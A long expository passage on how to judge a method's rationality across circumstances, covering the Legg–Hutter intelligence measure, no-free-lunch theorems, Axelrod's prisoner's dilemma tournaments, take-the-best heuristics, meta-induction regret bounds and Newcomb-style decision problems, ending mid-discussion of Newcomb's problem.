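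V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one millionth.

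Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and any equal positive weight would make the total infinite. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, make the same point by noting that no uniform probability distribution exists on the integers. Some environments must therefore count more than others, but this argument doesn't determine which ones. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter conclude that such tests already credit people for using the razor.

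An agent that reasons this way will sometimes lose. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and otherwise keeps it. By the 13th note any sensible player has learned to say yes, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, and their weighting is meant to make such reasoning score well on average.

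Specialists score poorly under the formula. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, would earn high reward in the chess environment and almost none elsewhere. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so its weight is small. Legg and Hutter argue that a very crude learner, which records the average reward that followed each action and usually repeats the best one, would score higher than Deep Blue. This ranking follows from the weights they chose. Someone who needed a method for playing chess would give chess a weight of 1 and rank Deep Blue higher.

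### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method gives the exact value of K. Suppose we have a 100-bit program that produces some environment and want to know whether a shorter one would do. We could run all the shorter programs and look at their output, but some of them will still be running after a year. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). So in general we can only find upper limits for K.

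Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating K by drawing programs at random. If a fair coin decides each bit, the probability of drawing a particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10), which is the weight they wanted to give it. They could therefore run an agent in each environment they drew and take the plain average of its rewards. This slightly changes the weighting, because every program that produces an environment now adds to that environment's weight, though the shortest adds the most.

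They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction for randomness. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They drew 10,000 samples per test for most agents. When comparing two agents, they recommended using the same programs for both, so that a difference in scores would not come from a difference in programs.

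When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated, at the top. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did worse relative to simpler agents because it learned slowly, but the order of the other agents stayed the same. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible and gives believable results, but not that the weights are right, because Legg and Veness judged the results by their own expectations about which agents were better.

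Schaul and colleagues would instead sample games written in a suitable description language. They admit that this restriction introduces a bias, but they think games are varied and interesting enough to justify it. They would also account for computing time, preferably by giving every agent the same amount and letting it choose when to stop practising and start being scored. They prefer this to dividing an agent's reward by the time it uses, which would let an agent that acted at random extremely fast turn a tiny reward into a high score.

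Scores can depend as much on the kind of environment as on the kind of agent. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, tested people and Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, on the same automatically generated tasks. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than the algorithm in this line of research, and they suspect that the tasks, which had simple random patterns, suited algorithms better than people.

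### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to define K, Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Legg and Veness point out that choosing a machine like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists.

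By a well-known theorem, switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translation program, because any such machine can use one to imitate any other. But a small change in K can change a weight a lot. If the fourth circumstance in the earlier table had a program one bit shorter than the other three, its weight would be twice theirs, and A, B and C would tie. If its program were two bits shorter, B would score highest. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the order of agents. In an earlier report, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they said they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but possibly significant for agents less complex than the machine.

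Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be as large as the scale allows, even for the most intelligent agent. That agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, calculated with the same weights as Υ, so by definition it gets the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter imagined an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores almost 0, and every agent that takes a different first action scores almost 1.

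They also showed that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. If this environment has enough weight, deviating is hardly ever worth the risk. The machine that produces this weighting can be fairly similar to an ordinary one. If it is built so that the policy scores within a thousandth of the maximum, a translator of about 10 bits is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on it.

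Dominance doesn't help either when the set contains all computable environments, because then no policy dominates any other. For any policy and any rival, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that gives the maximum reward from the moment the two first diverge, but only to an agent that acts as the policy does. Dominance was useful in the four-column table only because the table omitted the columns in which the worse method would have won.

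Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". They also describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, which suggests that a natural machine might give an objective ranking, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Legg and Veness found that their results kept the same pattern when they changed the order of the machine's output or the number of symbols on its tape, which affects how many actions and observations are possible. This suggests that small variations on one machine matter little, though they concede that they tried only one machine. Leike and Hutter's theorems show that if two machines people actually use disagreed, there would be no mathematical reason to trust one over the other, but they don't show that such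 machines disagree much.

The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction than for action. When a predictor that uses these weights forecasts a computable sequence of bits, switching machines adds only a limited number of errors. An agent, however, may never recover from a bad first action. It may also never discover that its weights were wrong if they keep it from trying the actions that would reveal the mistake.

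### No free lunch

When there are finitely many possible circumstances, we can weight them all equally, which may seem fairest if every weighting is disputable. However, no method is then better than any other.

Suppose a seller has three cars, each either sound (S) or faulty (F). A buyer inspects the first two and has to guess the condition of the third. One buyer always guesses that the third car is like the second, and another always guesses that it is the opposite. There are eight possible patterns. If the first two cars are sound, the pattern is SSS or SSF, and the first buyer is right about SSS while the second is right about SSF. Each of the other three inspection results also leaves two possible patterns, and each buyer is right about one of them, so each buyer is right in four patterns out of eight. Any other buyer, including one who always guesses "sound", is also right in four,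 however she uses the inspections.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state the general theorem in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every way of assigning a finite number *k* of possible labels to a finite set of items is equally likely, then any method of guessing the labels of unseen items from the labels of seen ones will be wrong, on average, in a proportion (*k* − 1)/*k* of cases, which is one half when there are two labels. This is because every possible label for an unseen item remains equally likely whatever labels the seen items have, so the seen labels contain no information about the unseen ones.

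Scientists often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data it has not yet used and keeping the one that does best. David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, considers a scientist who instead keeps the one that does worst (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). If all possible problems are weighted equally, this scientist does as well as one who keeps the best, because choosing a method by its past results is itself a method, and the theorems apply to it too.

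The usual reply is that real circumstances are not all equally likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all observations are equally possible "misguided". Lattimore and Hutter observe that if people have classified the sky as blue for a thousand years, equal weights would still make it as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. They add that almost all the assignments in the average are patternless, so a method gets little credit for finding patterns. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers rules that turn the answers to seven yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. There are 2¹²⁸ such rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A method that does well on the simple ones can lose its whole advantage by doing very slightly worse than chance on the far more numerous complex ones.

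Suppose most sellers of the three cars either look after them all or neglect them all, so that SSS and FFF each have a probability of 30% and the other six patterns share the remaining 40% equally. The buyer who expects the third car to be like the second is now right about 73% of the time, compared with about 27% for the buyer who expects the opposite.

Wolpert accepts that real problems may be far from uniform, and says he used the uniform distribution only as a tool for proving things. But he points out that unequal weights do not by themselves favour any method. Suppose SSS and SSF each have a probability of 40% and the other six patterns share the rest equally. Although this distribution is very uneven, the third car is still as likely to be faulty as sound whatever the first two are like, so every buyer is right half the time. If SSF and FFS were the common patterns, the buyer who expected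 the third car to be the opposite of the first two would do best. In Wolpert's formula, a method's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems. Someone who recommends a method therefore has to say which distribution she expects and why.

Lattimore and Hutter try to meet this demand with weights based on simplicity, much like those in the Legg–Hutter formula. They prove that some method does better than chance under these weights. They call this result "extremely weak" because the proof guarantees only some advantage, which may be tiny. The proof also relies on a reference machine. Their weights are more plausible than equal ones, since nobody expects the sky to turn green. But they are still an assumption about the world, as Wolpert said any such weights must be. He thinks scientists share a similar assumption when they trust cross-validation, and that nobody has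 yet managed to write it down.

### What a claim about many circumstances must specify

To give "This method is rational across circumstances" a definite meaning, a speaker has to specify:

- the circumstances, and how she divides them up
- the goal, the scale of the scores and the period over which she counts results
- the weights, if her rule uses any
- the rule for combining the scores
- the other methods in the comparison

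Some of these are matters of fact, such as what share of towns are crooked, which a survey could establish. Others depend on what the user of the method wants, such as how much a bad result next year matters compared with a good one today. The choice between an average and a worst case depends on how much the user knows about the probabilities and how much risk she is willing to accept.

She can often leave the weights vague. Anyone who gives the table's fourth circumstance a weight below 0.4, and weights the other three equally, will find that A has the best average. Similarly, if the newcomer's evidence suggests that crooked towns are rare, she doesn't need to know whether they make up 2% or 20% of the total, because inspecting is better on average in either case. But she does have to decide that she cares about the average. Maximin and minimax regret don't depend on how rare crooked towns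 are, and both favor going by mileage. Under maximin, this is because inspecting could leave her with $1,400, while the mileage rule never averages less than $1,600. Under minimax regret, it is because inspecting can cost her $200 compared with the better rule, while going by mileage can cost her only $150.

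## What contests between methods have found

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a contest that made all of these choices explicit. The methods were computer programs, the circumstances were the opponents they met in a game, the goal was to score points, and every opponent counted equally. Later researchers changed these choices and often got a different winner. Others have run similar contests between forecasting methods, and mathematicians have worked out how well someone can do by following whichever methods have the best records.

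### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

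When players repeat the game, one player's choice now can affect what the other does later, so no strategy is best against every opponent. Always defecting is the best reply to someone who always cooperates, but a bad reply to someone who cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again.

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a tournament whose entrants were mainly experts in game theory. They submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to get more stable scores. Each program in a match would score 600 points if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected.

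Tit for Tat, the simplest program submitted, won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs did well because they got about 600 points from each match with one another.

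A program called Joss is an example of how the others lost points. It played like Tit for Tat, except that after its opponent cooperated, it defected one time in ten. In one match with Tit for Tat, both cooperated for five rounds and then Joss defected. Tit for Tat copied the defection in the next round, Joss copied that one in the round after, and they kept taking turns defecting. In round 25 Joss made another unprovoked defection, and from then on both programs defected every time. Joss finished with 241 points and Tit for Tat with 236.

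Tit for Tat never scores more than its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won the tournament by scoring nearly as much as its opponents in matches where both scored well.

Tit for Tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). The 62 entrants could study the results of the first tournament before designing their programs, and the length of a match was now random so that nobody could plan a defection for the last round.

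### How the entrants decide the winner

A program's circumstances in a tournament are its opponents, so the list of entrants determines how much each circumstance counts. Axelrod had sent prospective entrants a sample program, Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. It would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone entered it in the second, and it came 24th. An opponent can exploit the rule by defecting every other round, which never provokes it to defect. That opponent averages 4 points a round, and Tit for Two Tats averages 1.5.

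Even Tit for Tat's first victory depended on a couple of opponents. One was Downing, a program that estimated how its opponent responded to its moves and chose accordingly. It first assumed that the opponent did not respond at all, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat and the program that came second, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, responded in ways that led Downing to cooperate, and both got about 600 points from it. The other six nice programs got between 158 and 309 points.

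Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the score of every pairing, so we can calculate the results without Downing. If all the other scores stay the same, Nydegger, which originally came third, wins with an average of 509, and Tit for Tat comes second with 498. If we also remove Graaskamp, another program against which only Tit for Tat scored close to 600 points, Tit for Tat falls to eighth out of 13, behind all the other nice programs.

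Rapoport and colleagues instead changed the format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and putting the winner of each group into a final. Tit for Tat won 11% of these tournaments, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. The nice programs together won 99.7%. So the first tournament is decent evidence for being nice among opponents like these, but much weaker evidence for Tit for Tat in particular.

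They also ranked the programs by the number of matches won. Tit for Tat came last because it cannot win a match. Someone who wants points for herself has no reason to mind if her opponent gets a few more. Only someone with a different goal, such as beating a rival, should prefer this ranking to one based on points. But different methods suit the two goals. In a larger tournament in 2004, with 223 programs, Rapoport and colleagues found that programs with more points tended to have fewer wins (a rank correlation of −0.45).

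The organizers of the 2004 tournament let each participant submit several programs, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) reports that these programs could recognize one another and colluded to raise the scores of a few. Three of them took the top places. Someone who entered a copy of one of those three without the other Southampton programs would have had no reason to expect a similar result.

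### A test with 195 strategies

Based on his results, Axelrod advised players not to envy the other player's score, not to be the first to defect, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. *Properties of winning strategies* (2025), a post by a co-author of the largest later study, says he generalized this advice from two rather similar tournaments.

That study is *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024). They took 195 strategies from a software library, most of them from the published literature. In each of about 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random and ran four tournaments. In the first, matches had a fixed number of rounds, from 1 to 200. The second added noise, a chance in each round that a player's move would flip to its opposite. In the third, each match could end at random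 after any round, and the fourth combined noise with a random ending. They measured a strategy's success by its median rank, on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last).

In the standard tournaments, Tit for Tat's median rank was 0.34, so it typically finished about a third of the way down. The leading strategy, Evolved HMM 5, had a median of 0.007. Ten of the top 15 came from *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017), which used search algorithms to adjust strategies until they scored well against more than 170 opponents. Most of those opponents came from the same library as the tournament players, so the strategies had largely been trained against the players they later met. They still had to do well against random selections of those players, but their success is little evidence of how they would do against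 strategies nobody had yet written.

Harper and colleagues had instead run a single tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, according to the preprint of their study. This repetition establishes the ranking in that tournament very precisely, but Glynatsi and colleagues' random draws are better evidence of how much a strategy's success depends on its opponents.

#### Noise and match length

When two copies of Tit for Tat play each other, a single mistaken move can make them take turns defecting, and each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake can restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long enough match, however rare the mistakes are, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves, so each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

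Strategies designed or trained for noise took several of the top places in the noisy tournaments. DBS came first, with a median rank of 0, which means that it won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered. These figures cover only tournaments in which the chance of a move being flipped was 0.1 or less. Glynatsi and Knight had earlier reported results for the whole range from 0 to 1, where a strategy called Grumpy led. MEM2 led among tournaments with a chance below 0.5. It makes sense to leave out tournaments in which most moves flip, because a strategy then mostly does the reverse of what its rule prescribes. But all three ranges sound like reasonable definitions of "noisy tournaments", and each produced a different winner.

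The length of a match matters because cooperation raises a player's score only if there is time to benefit from it. If a match has a probability *p* of ending after each round, it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Against Tit for Tat, a player who always cooperates expects 3/*p* points. One who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + 1/*p*. The two totals are equal when *p* is 0.5. Cooperating does better when *p* is lower (30 points to 14 at 0.1), and defecting does better when it is higher (5.25 to 3.75 at 0.8). In Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments, always defecting came second out of 195 strategies when *p* could take any value from 0 to 1, but dropped out of the top 15 when *p* was limited to 0.1 or less.

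#### What the winners had in common

Glynatsi and colleagues kept some of Axelrod's advice and rejected the rest. Being nice helped in long matches without noise, retaliating quickly helped in short matches, and letting some defections pass helped when there was noise. But complicated strategies often did very well, and winners tended to be a little envious, meaning they sometimes exploited their opponents. Harper and colleagues had found that their trained strategies cooperated with strong opponents and took advantage of weak ones. Strategies that try to extort points from everyone did badly, probably because they can't settle into cooperation when they play each other.

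Whether cooperating helped depended on the kind of tournament. In standard tournaments, strategies that cooperated more tended to place better. The correlation between cooperation rate and rank was −0.32, where a lower rank is better. In tournaments with noise, more cooperative strategies tended to place worse. The correlation was 0.30 with noise alone and about 0.60 with both noise and random endings. The winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament, and Glynatsi and colleagues recommend adapting to that average.

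These are correlations between features of existing strategies and their results, so they don't show that changing one feature would make a losing strategy win. For example, a strategy that copies its opponents will end up near the average rate of cooperation without being designed to. A strategy designed to match that average could cooperate with the wrong opponents.

Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy in the collection did well in every variation, though a few came close. One was Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, which Harper and colleagues had trained with a 5% chance of flipped moves. It placed in the top four in all four kinds of tournament when noise and the chance of ending were at most 0.1. Strategies trained without noise were more likely to do well only in the conditions they were trained in. Practice in varied circumstances seems to have produced a strategy that does well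 in more of them, but slightly less well in the easiest ones.

### Take-the-best

The trained strategies beat Tit for Tat because they could use more information about their opponents. In forecasting, however, a method can do worse by using more information, even when all of it is relevant. The best-known evidence for this comes from Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists who study heuristics.

One of their tasks is to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The forecaster has a list of cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when it distinguishes between the two at all. Here are two imaginary cities, with invented validities:

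| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 0.9 | no | no |
| First-division football team | 0.8 | yes | no |
| University | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Intercity trains | 0.7 | no | yes |

The rule called take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. Neither city is a state capital, so the forecaster then checks whether each has a football team. Only City A has one, so she answers A and ignores the other two cues.

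Tallying counts the cues on each side and gives them equal weight. Two cues favour B and one favours A, so the answer is B. Franklin's rule weights each cue by its validity and also gives B, by 1.4 to 0.8. Multiple regression, which is more elaborate, finds the weights that best fit cities whose populations are known.

Whether A or B is the better answer depends on how the cues are related. Suppose the cues' errors are independent and A and B start out equally likely to be the larger city. The football team then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while the university and the trains each multiply the odds in favour of B by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The combined odds are 5.44 to 4 in favour of B, a probability of about 58%. But if the cities with universities are exactly the ones with intercity trains, the train cue adds no information. The odds are then 4 to 2.33 in favour of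 A, a probability of about 63%, and ignoring the train cue, as take-the-best does, is correct.

Take-the-best can also be right when the cues are independent, if one is much better than the rest. With validities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for the last three cues, the odds for A would be 9 to 2.25. Whenever each cue outweighs all the later ones together, stopping at the first cue that differs gives the same answer as weighing all the cues correctly.

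#### Fitting and predicting

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tried these methods on 20 real data sets in 1999, in a chapter called *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* The questions ranged from school dropout rates to house prices. In each data set the methods had to say which of two items scored higher. Czerlinski and colleagues measured how well each method fitted the cases used to set it up, and then how well it predicted cases it had not used. The average percentages of correct answers were:

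| Method | Fitting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 77 | 68 |
| Take-the-best | 75 | 71 |
| Tallying | 73 | 69 |

Regression was the best at fitting and the worst at prediction. It lost nine percentage points on new cases, while each of the simple rules lost four.

The cause is overfitting. Any sample of cases contains accidental patterns as well as real ones. Regression can adjust every weight to fit the sample, so it partly fits the accidental patterns, which don't recur. Take-the-best learns only the order of the cues and which way each one points, and tallying learns only which way each one points, so accidental patterns affect them less.

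Ignoring a useful cue can improve predictions. Suppose a cue has a true effect of 0.2 on the outcome, on a scale where the cue and the random variation in the outcome both have a variance of 1. Leaving the cue out adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average squared error of the predictions. Including it adds about 1/*n* instead, because its effect has to be estimated from *n* cases and the estimate will be imperfect. With fewer than 25 cases, 1/*n* is more than 0.04, so a forecaster will usually predict better by leaving the cue out. With 1,000 cases, she should include it.

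The result therefore depends on how much data the methods had, and also on the form of the data. Czerlinski and colleagues reduced each cue to a yes or a no, which discards details that regression could have used. The table gives averages over 20 equally weighted data sets, so the three-point lead doesn't mean that take-the-best won on every one.

#### Where the simple rules lose

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a method ecologically rational when it fits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. Schurz and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig say that researchers should therefore ask in which environments a strategy is more accurate than rivals that need more information and computation, and in which it is less accurate.

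Jörg Rieskamp and Anja Dieckmann tried to answer this for take-the-best, using simulated and real data. According to Schurz, they found that methods that weigh all the cues tend to win when the cues overlap little, as in the independent version of the two cities. When the cues overlap a lot, take-the-best tends to win if the sample is small, and the methods do about equally well if it is large. But Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn constructed some environments where the cues overlap and weighing them all is still better, and others where the cues don't overlap and take-the-best is better.

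Later comparisons have used more data and stronger competing methods. In 2015, Özgür Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann tested simple rules on 63 natural data sets and found that the rules made substantial progress after only a few examples, which helps to explain their success with small samples. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed mathematically that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of a family of statistical methods, with ordinary regression at the other end. The methods in between use every cue but reduce the influence of uncertain ones, and in their simulations these methods predicted better than either extreme. So overfitting is a good reason to distrust the exact weights estimated from a small sample, but not a reason to discard the other cues if the forecaster can use them cautiously.

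Saving time is a separate reason to use take-the-best, which often stops after two or three cues. If each cue takes an hour to look up, a forecaster may sensibly accept slightly lower accuracy.

### Choosing methods by their record

According to ecological rationality, people should use the method that suits their environment, but someone new to an environment may not know which method that is. Peter Todd and Gigerenzer give rules for choosing, such as relying on recognition (guessing that the city you have heard of is the larger one) when it is right more than half the time. Schurz objects that people usually find out how often recognition is right only by using it, and that even when it is right more than half the time, they should not rely on it if they have a better method.

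He also argues that if there were a complete list of which method is best in which environment, looking up your environment and using the listed method would be the best method everywhere, so rationality would not be local. No such list can be complete, because no method of prediction is best in every possible environment. But people move between environments and cope fairly well, so they need a way of choosing methods that works across many environments.

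Schurz proposes meta-induction, which means choosing among methods, or combining them, according to how well they have done so far. It compares only accessible methods, which are those whose predictions the forecaster can obtain. A strategy is access-optimal if, in any environment, it does at least as well in the long run as the best accessible method.

Always following the method with the best record so far isn't access-optimal. Suppose two mechanics forecast whether each car will break down, and they are ranked by how many forecasts they get wrong. The first mechanic starts with a very slight lead. Whichever mechanic is ahead gets the next car wrong and the other gets it right, so the lead changes every time. Each mechanic is wrong on about half the cars, but a buyer who always trusts the current leader is wrong on every one.

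#### The regret bound

A weighted average avoids this problem. Suppose *N* methods make forecasts for *T* rounds, and each forecast has a loss between 0 and 1. The loss must be convex, meaning that the average of two forecasts never has a greater loss than the average of their losses. The distance between a forecast and the true value is one such loss.

At the start every method has a weight of 1. After that, a method whose losses add up to *L* has a weight of e^(−η*L*), where the number η determines how quickly the weights respond to the record. In each round the forecaster predicts the weighted average of all the forecasts. The proof that this works follows the total of the weights, *W*:

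1. *W* starts at *N*. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of the best method alone, which is e^(−η × the best method's total loss).
2. In each round *W* is multiplied by at most e^(−η × the forecaster's loss + η²/8). This follows from convexity and from a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1 (Hoeffding's lemma). So at the end *W* is at most *N* × e^(−η × the forecaster's total loss + η²*T*/8).
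3. The lower limit in step 1 can't exceed the upper limit in step 2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives: forecaster's total loss − best method's total loss ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

A forecaster who knows *T* in advance can make the right-hand side as small as possible by setting η to √(8 ln *N* / *T*). Dividing by *T* then gives the regret per round:

regret per round ≤ √(ln *N* / (2*T*))

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.034 per round, or 34 over the whole run. The best choice of η is about 0.136, so a method whose total loss is 10 lower than another's has nearly four times its weight. With 1,000 methods instead of 10, the bound rises only to 0.059. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

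Schurz himself favours attractivity weighting, which uses slightly different weights, based on how much better each method has done than the combined forecast. Its standard guarantee is weaker (√(*N*/*T*) per round, or 0.1 in the same example), but it works without knowing *T* in advance, and its regret also vanishes in the long run.

#### What the guarantee is worth

The proof assumes nothing about the environment, so it holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, or if an opponent who knows the forecaster's rule picks the outcomes. Most of the weight will go to whichever methods work better, whether they extrapolate from the past or expect reversals. Schurz therefore offers access-optimality as at least a partial answer to the problem of induction. The argument isn't circular, because it rests on mathematics and not on induction's past success.

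This is a reason to follow the record, but if all ten methods are wrong nearly all the time, the weighted average may be too. The guarantee is only that the average will stay close to the best of the methods in hand, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. It is weak in the short run. With 10 methods and 10 rounds the bound is 0.34, a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is almost no help to someone who will buy ten cars in her life.

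Many choices don't meet the conditions. A buyer can't take the average of "buy" and "don't buy". She can instead pick a method at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the bound then applies to her expected loss as long as the outcomes don't depend on her random picks. A more serious problem is that she has to see how every method would have done in each round. With forecasts she usually can, but someone who rejects a car may never learn whether it would have run. Mathematicians have found strategies for this case too, but their guarantees are weaker because the user has to use some rounds to try methods that look worse.

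#### Changing environments

The bound compares the forecaster with the best single method over the whole run, which may be a poor standard in a changing environment. Suppose method A loses 0.1 a round for 500 rounds and then 0.6 a round for the next 500, while method B does the reverse. Each loses 350 in total, and the bound guarantees that the weighted average loses no more than about 369. A forecaster who switched from A to B after round 500 would have lost only 100.

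Schurz and Thorn's solution is to use local methods, each suited to some kind of environment, to make predictions, and attractivity weighting to combine them. If another way of combining methods does better in certain environments, Schurz recommends adding it to the set of methods and letting the weighting determine how much to rely on it. He advises against replacing attractivity weighting with it, because that would give up the general guarantee.

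In the example, the forecaster could add the rule "Use whichever of A and B did better over the last 20 rounds." This rule switches methods about ten rounds after the change and loses about 106 in total. With three methods, exponential weighting limits her total regret to about 23, so she now loses at most about 129. If the environment had changed in every round, the new rule would have been useless, but including it would have raised the bound on her regret by only about 5 over the 1,000 rounds.

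Attractivity weighting can favor a rule only if someone has thought of it. Schurz and Thorn found that other ways of combining methods, such as Franklin's rule, do better than attractivity weighting in some environments and worse in others. A forecaster who already knows that she is in an environment where another way does better can improve her predictions by using that knowledge directly, since it would take many rounds for the weights to reflect it.

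## Circumstances that reward or punish the method itself

In Axelrod's tournaments and in the forecasting contests, a method's score depended on the moves or predictions it produced. In other circumstances, the outcome depends on how a person reasons, or on what someone else expects her to do. Reasoning well can then leave her worse off, and some philosophers conclude that success is a poor test of rationality.

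### Parfit's robber

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an armed robber breaks into a house and threatens to kill the owner's children unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. Even if the owner opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family, since they could identify him. So the owner takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and would therefore like them killed. Threats don't work on someone in this state, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out, and his best move is to leave before the police arrive.

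Parfit called this a case of "rational irrationality". Taking the drug was an excellent means to the owner's end, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. David Gauthier held in 1986 that a disposition is rational if no other would give its holder better expected results. As Greene (2018) explains in *Success-First Decision Theories*, Gauthier also held that acting on a rational disposition is rational. That would make the owner's ravings rational, which is hard to believe.

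*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a similar case without a drug. A blackmailer has information whose publication would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. If her predictions are perfect, a victim who would pay gets a blackmail letter and loses $1,000, whereas one who would refuse never hears from her. If she wrongly targets refusers 0.09% of the time, they lose $900 on average, which is still less than payers lose. Being disposed to refuse therefore leaves a victim better off on average, even though a refuser who does get a letter loses $1,000,000 when he could have paid $1,000.

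### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the most famous case of this kind in 1969, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. A woman sees two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. The day before, someone who predicts such choices correctly 99% of the time predicted hers. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows how he decided what to put in the box and how accurate his predictions are.

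| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The averages in the last column are based on the predictor being right 99% of the time, so the $1,000,000 box is full for 99% of people who take only that box (0.99 × $1,000,000) and 1% of people who take both (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000). But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and in either column taking both boxes gives $1,000 more.

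Under evidential decision theory, she weights each outcome by its probability given that she makes the choice in question. Choosing one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected value is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and she takes one. With these prizes, she would do the same for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05%.

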